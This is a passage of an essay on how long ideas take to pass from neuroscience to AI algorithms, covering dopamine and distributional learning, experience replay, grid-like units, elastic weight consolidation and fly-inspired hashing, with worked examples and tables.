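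Later research has mostly supported the finding that the cells vary, but has raised doubts about why. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar patterns in part of the frontal cortex in monkeys, but notes that the theory does not explain all the diversity there. AZoLifeSciences' *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025) describes a Harvard study that found a circuit in mice that tracks how variable rewards are. The circuit is in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

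Doubts about the distributional account come from other explanations of why dopamine cells differ. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that the mouse study did not address how the unequal weights arise, and proposes that they come from how cells scale their responses. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that separate groups of dopamine cells carry different mixtures of information about reward and behaviour. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) attributes differences between regions to learned values fading at different rates. None of these papers refutes the distributional account, but differences among dopamine cells are weaker evidence for it if other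 mechanisms also produce them.

### From nine years to three

The 1997 dopamine paper came nine years after Sutton's algorithm, and the mouse study came three years after distributional learning. These two intervals alone don't establish that ideas now cross between the fields three times as fast.

| | Temporal-difference learning | Distributional learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1988 | 2017 |
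| Recordings | 1990–1993 | 2015 |
| Match with the brain | 1996 and 1997 | 2020 |
| Years from algorithm to match | 8 or 9 | 3 |
| Years from last recordings to match | 3 or 4 | 5 |

Two cases are too few to show a trend, and whether the lag grew or shrank between them depends on the starting point. Theorists in the 1990s had to wait for the recordings, whereas in 2017 the data already existed. If the lag is measured from the recordings, the later match took slightly longer. The 2017 date is also debatable, because Dabney and colleagues cite a 2010 paper as an earlier example of distributional learning, and starting there would make the lag ten years.

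Other differences had little to do with how fast ideas spread. Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind worked on both the 2017 algorithms and the mouse study, so nobody had to find the idea in another field's journals. Publication delays probably also played a part. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the 1996 paper seven times. Right truncation applies here too. Even a real fall in the lag would show only that neuroscientists had become quicker to use ideas from machine learning.

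### Confirming algorithms instead of supplying them

Gershman concludes that engineers should look to neuroscience for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, he takes this as a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. It isn't proof, because the brain may lack a good algorithm or use a poor one. He thinks the clue is most useful when benchmarks can't separate rival algorithms. He uses "convergence" loosely, because the mouse study looked for an algorithm that its researchers already knew.

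In a debate with the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021), Gershman argued that engineers need a computational framework to make use of brain data, but that an engineer who already has the framework can build it without the data. The mouse recordings illustrate the need for a framework. The title of the Harvard group's 2016 analysis of the task with varying drops described dopamine neurons as sharing a common response function. A 2003 paper had mentioned differences between cells, but only in a footnote. The differences seemed to be a code only after engineers had built an algorithm that relied on such differences.

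Summerfield accepted the dilemma but thought neuroscience could still contribute, mainly through tools and approaches such as knowing how to frame a research question and design a task to test it. He may well be right, but we can't measure a lag for contributions of that kind.

Gershman's claim that an engineer with a theory can do without the data is less convincing, because an engineer may have several theories, and brain data could help choose between them, as Gershman's own proposal implies. In the two dopamine cases, though, confirmation came too late to affect the choice. Engineers had many working applications of temporal-difference learning by 1997, and distributional methods had raised game scores well before the mouse study. Finding a similar code in mice doesn't settle why distributional methods help a machine. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement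 Learning* (2019) noted that there was still little theory to explain the gains, and that most of the evidence came from deep networks.

Convergence is also subject to survivorship bias. The two matches with dopamine are famous, but there is no comparable list of algorithms that neuroscientists looked for in the brain and failed to find. Without one, it is hard to say how much a match should raise confidence in an algorithm.

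## Hippocampal replay and grid cells in learning agents

DeepMind researchers have linked two of their learning agents to the hippocampus, which mammals need for remembering places and events, and to the cortex beside it. The older agent learned to play Atari video games partly by storing its experiences and learning from them again later, and rats' brains seem to do something similar during sleep. The newer one finds its way through virtual mazes using units that resemble grid cells, which track an animal's position. The lags are 19 and 13 years, counting from the best-known recordings of each kind of brain activity, but the Atari agent's method appeared in the machine-learning literature before the sleep recordings were published.

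### What sleeping rats replay

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one particular spot, so a recording from enough of them reveals where the animal is. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published recordings from 50 to 100 place cells at a time, made while rats looked for food on a raised platform and while the rats slept before and afterwards. According to a review by Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, cells that fired together on the platform because their spots overlapped also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed. They had not done so in the sleep beforehand, so the pattern presumably came from the experience.

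Later work from the same group showed that the cells also kept their relative timing, which the group called replay. Pairs of cells can't reveal a whole route, but Lee and Wilson then matched whole sequences of cells to the routes that rats had just run along a track. Each replay typically lasted 100 to 300 milliseconds and was about twenty times faster than the real run.

The lag could also be measured from as early as 1989, when Pavlides and Winson first studied the effect, according to *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*. They either let a rat run through a place cell's preferred spot or kept the rat out of it, and found that the cell's activity during later sleep reflected whether the rat had been there.

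In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain what replay is for. It starts from a weakness of artificial neural networks. Training a network on a second task tends to overwrite the weights that the first task needs. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, summarise how the brain might avoid this. The hippocampus stores a new experience after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly. Replay during rest presents the stored experiences to the neocortex gradually, mixed with others, so that new learning doesn't wipe out the old. Researchers had already met the problem in artificial networks, so some ideas here passed from machine learning to neuroscience before any passed back.

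It is hard to say when this interpretation became accepted. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* notes that older two-stage theories of memory, including one by David Marr, had already influenced how researchers read the early results. In 2018, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues still described the support for replay's role in storing memories as considerable but not unanimous.

### How the Atari agent reuses its experience

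Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to play from the pixels on the screen. For each joystick action a available in situation s, the network predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest prediction, or occasionally a random one so that it keeps exploring.
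2. It stores a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that holds the last million frames, called the replay buffer.
3. It draws 32 records at random from the buffer.
4. For each record, it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts the weights to bring its prediction closer to that target.

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the prediction for the best action in the next situation, and the difference between target and prediction is again a temporal-difference error.

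Mnih and colleagues justify the buffer on engineering grounds. It lets the agent learn from each experience many times, and drawing examples at random breaks up runs of nearly identical video frames. Without random draws, the agent can get caught in a feedback loop. If it currently prefers to move left, most of its new examples come from the left-hand side, and training on those can make its predictions worse.

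The agent outscored earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three. It averaged 168 points in Breakout against the human's 31, but 1,952 in Q*bert against the human's 18,900. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the work to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the agent beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them.

The 2015 agent also had a target network, a second copy of the network that changes only at intervals. The agent uses this copy to compute its targets, which would otherwise shift with every adjustment. Slides from David Silver's talk at ICLR (2015), a machine-learning conference, give scores with each component switched off:

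| Game | Full agent | No replay | No target network | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 10 | 241 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 142 | 831 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 1,003 | 823 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 373 | 826 | 302 |

Removing replay lowered the agent's score by between 61% and 97%. In every game except Seaquest, this was a larger drop than removing the target network caused, and nobody seems to claim a biological origin for that component. Five games is a small selection, and an agent designed around replay would naturally do worse without it. Still, drops this large leave little doubt that replay mattered, though they don't show whether the idea came from the brain.

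### Experience replay in 1991

Mnih and colleagues credit experience replay to Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University, and their 26 references include no neuroscience. They cite a 1993 report, but Lin had already presented the method at a conference in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991), and a journal version followed a year later.

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) describes a simulated creature that has to find food while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. Existing algorithms learned such tasks slowly. They used each experience to adjust the network once, then discarded the experience. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are best not repeated. He stored experiences and presented them to the learning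 algorithm again, as if the agent were reliving them.

To see the benefit, suppose an agent walks from A to B to C and then reaches food worth 1. All predictions start at 0, later rewards count in full, and each update corrects half the error. On the first trip, only the prediction for C changes, because the agent leaves A and B before it has any reason to expect food.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
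| After one trip | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After a second trip, no replay | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After one trip and one backward replay | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Without replay, the agent needs three trips before it expects food at A. If it replays the first trip once in reverse, working back from the food to A, it learns to expect food there after only one trip.

Lin recommended replaying experiences in backward order. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported that rats that pause to eat at the end of a track replay the route in reverse, an order in which the place cells never fire during normal running. As with dopamine, engineers had the method first, about 15 years before neuroscientists recorded it in the brain.

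Lin also saw that old experiences can mislead an agent if the rules of its environment change, and that replaying one lucky escape too often can teach it that a dangerous action is safe. His explanation of the method does not mention sleep or the hippocampus, and he used the word "replay" several years before Wilson and McNaughton's group applied it to place cells.

The lag for replay therefore depends heavily on which papers mark its beginning and end:

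| Clock starts with | Lin's conference paper (1991) | Atari agent (2013) | *Nature* paper (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlides and Winson (1989) | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Wilson and McNaughton (1994) | −3 | 19 | 21 |
| Complementary learning systems (1995) | −4 | 18 | 20 |

Measuring the lag to Lin's 1992 journal article instead adds one to each figure in the first column. The positive figures in the top row of that column aren't evidence of a fast transfer, since there is no sign that Lin drew on the 1989 study.

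### The claim that replay came from the brain

Hassabis and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2017 that experience replay was "directly inspired by theories" of how the brain's memory systems interact. They suggested thinking of the Atari agent's buffer as "a very primitive hippocampus". They do not mention Lin in their passage on replay. Two years earlier, Kumaran and Hassabis had called the mechanism "neurobiologically inspired". Others have repeated the idea; an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the Atari agent as partly "a digital echo of hippocampal replay".

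The 2015 Atari paper gives a biological account of replay that the 2013 paper lacks. Hassabis and Kumaran co-wrote only the later paper, which calls replay biologically inspired and cites the 1995 theory alongside Lin. But the agent already had a working replay buffer by 2013, so the later citation is poor evidence that the theory shaped the design.

The buffer also had a purely engineering precursor. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller, later a co-author of the 2013 paper, published a method that trained a network on a stored batch of experiences. Mnih and colleagues call it perhaps the most similar earlier work. They say they replaced its updates over the whole batch with updates on small random samples so that the computation per update would not grow with the amount of stored data.

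A weaker version of the claim might still be true. Lin's method had existed for two decades without becoming a default in the field, and researchers who knew the hippocampus well may have been quicker to see its promise. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and may remember conversations that were never cited. He and his colleagues say that AI researchers have often borrowed from neuroscience without acknowledging it. But they wrote their review to argue that neuroscience is important for AI, and they define neuroscience broadly enough to include psychology, so they probably credit it generously.

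The Atari agent's replay is closer to complementary learning systems theory than to the recordings from rats. Rats replay stretches of a route in order, forwards or backwards, while the agent draws isolated moments at random to break up their order. The agent does mix old experiences with new ones, in line with the theory, but an engineer worried about correlated examples would shuffle them anyway.

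Replay therefore looks mostly like convergence, perhaps with some later influence from neuroscience. It does not meet the test for a documented transfer, so the 19-year figure should not be averaged with the neocognitron's 18.

Episodic control has a better claim. An agent using it repeats what worked in similar situations instead of waiting for a network to learn gradually. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued in 2007 that the hippocampus could support this kind of decision, and that it should be especially useful when an animal has little experience of its surroundings. A DeepMind team built it into an Atari agent in 2016. For each game situation, the agent stores the highest return that has followed each action. In a new situation, it averages each action's stored returns across the most similar past situations and picks the action with the highest average.

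Hassabis and colleagues report striking gains over deep networks early in training, as Lengyel and Dayan's 2007 theory predicted. The lag to first use was nine years, counting from that theory, which was a computational model. Lengyel and Dayan published it at a machine-learning conference, so engineers could find the idea without reading neuroscience journals.

### How grid cells measure distance

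In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues, working in May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory in Norway, reported an unexpected firing pattern in cells of the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A place cell usually fires in one spot in a small enclosure, but each of these cells, called grid cells, fired in many spots, spaced evenly in a triangular lattice that covered the whole floor. The spacing varies among grid cells.

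A repeating signal seems a poor way to mark a position, but several of them together work well. Take a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 11. One group of cells repeats every 3 steps and another every 4, so each group gives only the remainder after division by 3 or by 4:

| | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Remainder after dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal at position 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Food at position 7 | 1 | 3 |
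| Food minus animal | 2 | 1 |

No two positions in the corridor share the same pair of remainders, so seven signals (three in one group and four in the other) can identify twelve places. The last row shows the food's remainders minus the animal's, with 3 added where the answer is negative. The only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 2 and 1 is 5, which is the distance from the animal to the food. Theorists have proposed that animals use grid cells in roughly this way to head straight for a goal, even along a route they have never taken.

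### The navigation agent of 2018

Thirteen years after the discovery of grid cells, Andrea Banino and colleagues published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018) in *Nature*. Most of the team worked at DeepMind. Caswell Barry, who co-wrote the replay review, was also an author, so this team too included an expert on the biology.

The researchers began with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, received the speed and turning of a simulated rat. The researchers trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of head-direction cells, which signal which way an animal is facing. Although nobody had programmed a lattice into the network, about a quarter of the units in one of its layers had grid-like firing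 patterns after training. These patterns appeared only when the researchers used dropout or a similar technique during training.

The team then connected this network to a reinforcement-learning agent and placed the agent in virtual mazes, which it saw in first person. The agent found goals more successfully than agents without the grid-like units and outscored an expert human player. When previously closed doors were opened, it took shortcuts through them. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing other units did, which is stronger evidence that the agent was using them than their resemblance to grid cells alone.

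It is debatable how much of this transferred from the 2005 finding. Banino and colleagues cite the finding, and they chose path integration because of theories about what grid cells do. But they built place cells and head-direction cells into the training, rather than grid cells. Counting from place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971, would make the lag 47 years. Thirteen years is the fairer figure for the project as a whole because its stated aim was to use the functions of grid cells, though this is a weaker case of transfer than the neocognitron's copied layers.

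### Do grid cells emerge by themselves?

Grid-like units attracted attention because their emergence suggested that any system that learns to navigate well might arrive at the brain's solution. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration under different settings. Most learned the task, but only a small minority developed grid-like units.

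Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers had designed the simulated place cells in the training target. Grids tended to appear when each place cell had an excited centre surrounded by a ring of inhibition, but not when it had a simple bump of activity. Numbers the researchers had chosen also determined the spacing of the grids. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that such networks were not evidence that grid cells arise from the demands of navigation, because the designers had, in effect, selected settings that produced them.

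Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose earlier models were among those criticised, replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that their published theory already specified which place-cell shapes should give hexagonal grids and that the new simulations agreed with it, so grids were a predictable result under known conditions rather than a fragile accident. The two sides disagree less about the simulations than about whether it is reasonable to assume those conditions hold in a brain. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks without place-cell targets and obtained grids of several sizes, but they designed the training objective around properties that a good code for space should have.

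The criticism mainly concerns what such networks can teach neuroscientists, and it doesn't invalidate the navigation agent's scores. It also slightly strengthens the case for a transfer from neuroscience. Grids that appeared whatever the settings would be a clear case of convergence, but if researchers have to know what they are looking for and adjust the training until it appears, the 2005 finding has influenced the design through those adjustments.

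### Where the methods stand

| Method | First use | Benchmark success | Standard use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 1991, without a known debt to neuroscience | 2013, on Atari games | From about 2015, in one branch of reinforcement learning |
| Episodic control | 2016 | Partial: gains early in training on Atari games | Not reached |
| Grid-like units | 2018 | Only in mazes chosen by the researchers | Not reached |

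Replay quickly became a default after the Atari agent succeeded. By late 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay* was using random replay as its baseline, and it outperformed that baseline on 41 of 49 games by replaying important experiences more often. Hassabis and colleagues compare this with evidence from 2009 that the hippocampus favours rewarding events. That evidence may have encouraged the idea, but Mnih and colleagues had already suggested it in 2013, citing an engineering technique from 1993. Replay is still standard in algorithms that can learn from old behaviour. It never became universal because algorithms that learn only from the agent's current behaviour have little use for a large buffer.

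Grid-like units have had much less influence on engineering. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues hoped that grid codes might organise abstract knowledge as well as space, because a brain-imaging study had found signs of them in people sorting objects by abstract features. They cautioned that the claim needed much more work. No widely used AI system is known to have adopted grid-like units for either purpose.

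## Synapse stabilisation and elastic weight consolidation

Replay is one way to keep a network from forgetting an old task when it learns a new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which a team mostly from DeepMind published in December 2016, instead makes the weights most important to the old task harder to change, as the brain may do with some of its synapses. The lag is up to 12 years, depending on which of the cited findings we measure from.

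### Why networks forget

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of loss in artificial networks in 1989. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting because a network can forget the old task completely. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* traces it to how networks store what they learn. Each memory is spread over many weights that also store other memories, so changing the weights for one memory disturbs the others.

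Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old examples would have to grow with each new task.

### Spines that outlast later learning

Most excitatory synapses in the brain sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on the branches where a neuron receives signals. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, followed individual spines in the mouse cortex. Learning made some spines form and others disappear, and the amount of change correlated with how much the mice improved. According to the review *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, some of the new spines lasted for weeks, and the number of stable spines correlated with performance.

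Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found that different movement tasks set off calcium spikes on different branches of the same neurons, which might help keep the memories separate. In September 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues reported using light to shrink the spines that had grown stronger while mice learned a movement. The mice lost the skill, which is better evidence than a correlation because it suggests that the memory depended on those spines. The University of Tokyo reported that the spines were concentrated in about 10 to 20% of the neurons.

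Kirkpatrick and colleagues summarised these experiments as showing that learning enlarges some spines, that the enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other things, and that the animal loses the skill if they are erased. They cite the 2009 paper for the enlargement, although its abstract is about spines forming and disappearing. The algorithm needs only the idea that some connections become stable, so the difference hardly matters for it.

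Theorists already had the idea in 2005, when Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott published the cascade model. In this model, a synapse is either weak or strong but also has several levels of stability. A synapse at a shallow level switches easily between weak and strong. Repeated signals in the same direction push it to a deeper level, where it is harder to switch. A population of such synapses can store new memories quickly and still keep some old ones for a long time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite this model and a 2016 successor by Marcus Benna and Fusi.

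### How the algorithm protects a weight

EWC works in three steps:

1. Train the network on task A and save its final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate how important each weight is to task A.
3. Train on task B, but add a penalty for moving important weights away from their saved values.

In the third step, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and Fᵢ is its importance. The number λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

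The importance Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to a small change in the weight. It is the squared rate at which the logarithm of the probability the network gives to an answer changes with the weight, averaged over answers and examples from task A. Near the best weights for task A, Fᵢ also approximates how sharply the error on A rises when the weight changes.

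This can work because a large network usually has many weight settings that perform equally well on A, and one of them may also perform well on B.

Take a network with only two weights. After task A both equal 1, with importances F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 1. Task B needs the weights to add up to 5, so let its error be ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 5)², and let λ be 0.1. The penalised error is lowest where the pull of task B on each weight equals the pull of its spring:

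5 − θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.1 × 10 × (θ₁ − 1) = 0.1 × 1 × (θ₂ − 1)

The solution is θ₁ = 1.25 and θ₂ = 3.5. The table compares this solution with the results of training on B without a penalty, and with a penalty that gives both weights an importance of 10. The last column estimates the damage to task A as ½ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − 1)², using the true importances.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum (task B needs 5) | Added error on task A |
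|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Then B, no penalty | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.4 |
| Then B, equal penalty | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Then B, EWC | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 3.4 |

EWC learns task B mostly by changing the weight that matters less to task A. The equal penalty does worse on both tasks because it limits changes to that weight, which could change with little harm to task A.

### Digits and Atari games

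Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each new task they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. They gave it no further training on earlier arrangements. With ordinary training it forgot them, and with an equal penalty on all weights it could not learn the new ones properly. With EWC it learned the new arrangements and remembered the old ones. Earlier attempts had worked reasonably well on at most two arrangements, whereas EWC learned many in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. If scrambled digits count as a task the field cares about, first use and benchmark success came in the same paper.

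In the harder Atari test, an agent practised ten games in random order, returning to some of them later. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC it learned several, though it did not match ten separate agents trained on one game each. The researchers ran the comparison four times on each of ten sets of games, drawn from 19 that the ordinary agent could play at human level.

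To keep the games apart, the agent used not only EWC but also a way to recognise which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate replay buffer for each.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. According to the Fisher information, this noise should not have affected the agent's output, but it lowered the score about as much as the kind of noise that EWC permits. They concluded that EWC was probably overconfident in treating some weights as unimportant.

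### How the start date changes the lag

The EWC paper appeared as a preprint in December 2016 and in a journal in March 2017. Subtracting calendar years gives these lags to first use:

| Clock starts with | Preprint (2016) | Journal (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade model (2005) | 11 | 12 |
| First cited imaging study (2009) | 7 | 8 |
| Latest cited experiments (2015) | 1 | 2 |

The latest of these experiments came about 15 months before the preprint. Measuring from Benna and Fusi's model would cut the lag to zero. All of these papers are in the same reference list, so a writer could make this transfer look almost instantaneous or about as slow as the perceptron's without getting any date wrong.

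The one-year lag is the hardest to defend because EWC uses nothing specific to the 2015 experiments. They strengthened the evidence, but the algorithm could have taken the same form in 2014. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* lists Cichon and Gan's finding about separate dendritic branches among the inspirations for EWC, although EWC does not model them.

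The 2005 model is a stronger candidate for the starting point. It separates how easily a synapse changes from how strong it is, and EWC similarly gives each weight an importance as well as a value. But EWC does not copy the model's levels of stability. The neocognitron's lag is measured from recordings of the brain, so the 2009 study is the better starting point for comparing EWC with it, and it gives a lag of 7 years.

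Here the theory came before the imaging, so the lag is longest, rather than shortest, when measured from the computational model. It is harder to date an accepted interpretation. In 2026, *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* still described the factors that determine how long spines last as only partially understood, so engineers evidently used the idea before neuroscientists had settled the question.

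Claudia Clopath, who had published her own model of synaptic consolidation in 2008, co-authored the paper, as did Kumaran and Hassabis. As with the mouse dopamine study, the short lag is probably due in part to the team's expertise.

### Whether the equation needed the biology

The penalty also follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities when new data arrive. Training on task A in effect gives a probability distribution for each weight. The data may determine some weights precisely and leave others uncertain. These distributions then become the starting point for task B.

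Written as logarithms, with D_A and D_B for the data from the two tasks, the rule is

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is minus the error on task B. The last does not depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains everything the network learned from A, but it is too complicated to calculate exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θᵢ* and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. The logarithm of each curve is a constant minus ½Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², which gives the EWC penalty with λ = 1. Other values of λ make the protection stronger or weaker.

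The derivation uses no facts about synapses. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) also obtains EWC as a special case of a more general Bayesian method. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that Robert French and Nick Chater had already used a quadratic penalty to preserve old learning in 2002, three years before the cascade model. They describe that method as slow and limited to small models, and their own version as efficient enough for large networks.

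The biology may have prompted the work, even though the equation did not require it. The Bayesian tools and the problem of forgetting were well known by the early 1990s, and people who thought about stable synapses may have been quicker to apply those tools to the problem. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say they built the algorithm "out of neurobiological observations", and DeepMind (2017) says in a blog post that the work was based on neuroscientific theories. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) more cautiously calls the method "loosely inspired" by neuroscience and presents the Bayesian argument as a separate motivation.

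EWC passes the test for a documented transfer, because the paper that introduced it cites the neuroscience findings and protecting individual connections is central to the design. It is a clearer case than the Atari agent's replay buffer, which existed before the paper that gave it a biological explanation. But EWC took only the general idea of protecting important connections from biology, and it uses statistics to measure their importance.

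### EWC in 2025 and 2026

Van de Ven reports that a large proportion of studies on continual learning, the field that tries to prevent forgetting, still use EWC as a baseline. EWC does well on easy tests. In his own experiments, networks learned to tell apart five pairs of digits, one pair after another, and their final average accuracy was 99.1% with EWC and 85.4% without it. When the pairs were categories of small photographs, the figures were 84.9% and 69.5%. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting with EWC on scrambled and rotated digits, though the networks learned new tasks slightly less well.

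In van de Ven's tests, the network had a separate set of outputs for each pair of categories, so it only had to choose between two. EWC does far worse when the network must choose among all the categories it has seen so far. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reports that EWC's final accuracy was only about 4 to 21% in tests of this kind on three sets of photographs.

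Liu and Chang attribute EWC's low final accuracy to its importance estimates. For weights in the last layer, the usual calculation multiplies the importance by the square of the gap between the network's predicted probability and the right answer. The squared gap is 0.25 when the network gives the right category a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0001 when the probability is 0.99. The better the network has learned a task, the less important its weights appear, so EWC barely protects them. Their correction reverses the sign of the network's raw scores during this calculation, which raises final accuracy to between 12% and 66%.

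Results with language models are mixed. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of tasks and averaged their final scores, where 1 is the maximum. The TRACE sequence has eight varied tasks, and MedCL has ten biomedical ones.

| | Gemma-2 9B, TRACE | Llama-3.1 8B, TRACE | Gemma-2 9B, MedCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
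| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

O-LoRA, which adds a small new set of weights for each task, came out ahead in all three settings. EWC helped Gemma a great deal on TRACE, where it nearly matched replaying 10% of the old examples (0.542), but made almost no difference in the other two settings. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though they tuned the strength of EWC's penalty. They suggest that EWC performs poorly partly because each weight in a language model contributes to many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one task also hinders others. EWC also required 6.5 gigabytes of storage per task.

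Researchers still use elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) combines it with small sets of added weights and reports less forgetting on most tasks with the language model T5-large. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) compares a new design against a version of EWC, using models of only about 6.5 million weights.

None of these studies mentions a large deployed model that relies on EWC. Developers do not always publish their training methods, so some may use it privately, but nothing suggests that it is a default. Ten years after its first use, EWC is a standard point of comparison for researchers who study forgetting, but it has not become standard in machine learning as a whole.

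## The shortest lags: fly smell circuits and human dendrites

Two recent transfers look faster than any of the early ones. A search algorithm modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell came out four years after the wiring study it relies on. A new kind of unit for neural networks followed within three months of the recordings from human brain cells that inspired it. Both count as documented transfers because the engineers cite the finding and it shaped the design, but there is no sign that either method has become a default.

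### How a fly labels a smell

A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, so its brain first represents an odour as about 50 numbers. These signals reach about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, the part of the insect brain that links smells to rewards and punishments. In *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2013), Caron, Ruta and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each cell received a different and apparently random combination.

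Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, described the circuit as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Adjust the 50 signals so that their average is about the same for every odour, whether strong or faint.
2. Pass them to 2,000 cells, each of which adds up about six inputs chosen at random.
3. Silence all but the most active 5% of the cells, which leaves about 100. In the fly, a single inhibitory neuron does this.

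The cells that remain active are the odour's tag. Similar odours get overlapping tags, so a fly that has learned to avoid one odour will also avoid others like it.

A toy version needs only five inputs and eight cells. Each cell adds two inputs, and the three most active cells form the tag. Let odour A be (8, 6, 3, 2, 1), odour B (7, 7, 4, 1, 1) and odour C (1, 2, 3, 6, 8). All three add up to 20, so the first step is already done. Bold type marks the cells that stay active:

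| Inputs the cell adds | Odour A | Odour B | Odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **14** | **14** | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | **11** | **11** | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | **10** | 8 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | **11** | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 8 | **10** |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 | **11** |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 | **14** |

A and B, which are similar, share two of their three active cells. C shares none with either.

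### The same trick for searching images

Search engines face a related problem when they look for the pictures most like a given one, because comparing it with every picture in a collection of billions takes too long. Locality-sensitive hashing gives each item a short code, chosen so that similar items tend to get similar codes, and then compares only the codes. In the ordinary method, the program computes each entry in the code by multiplying every input by a random number and adding up the results, using new random numbers for each entry.

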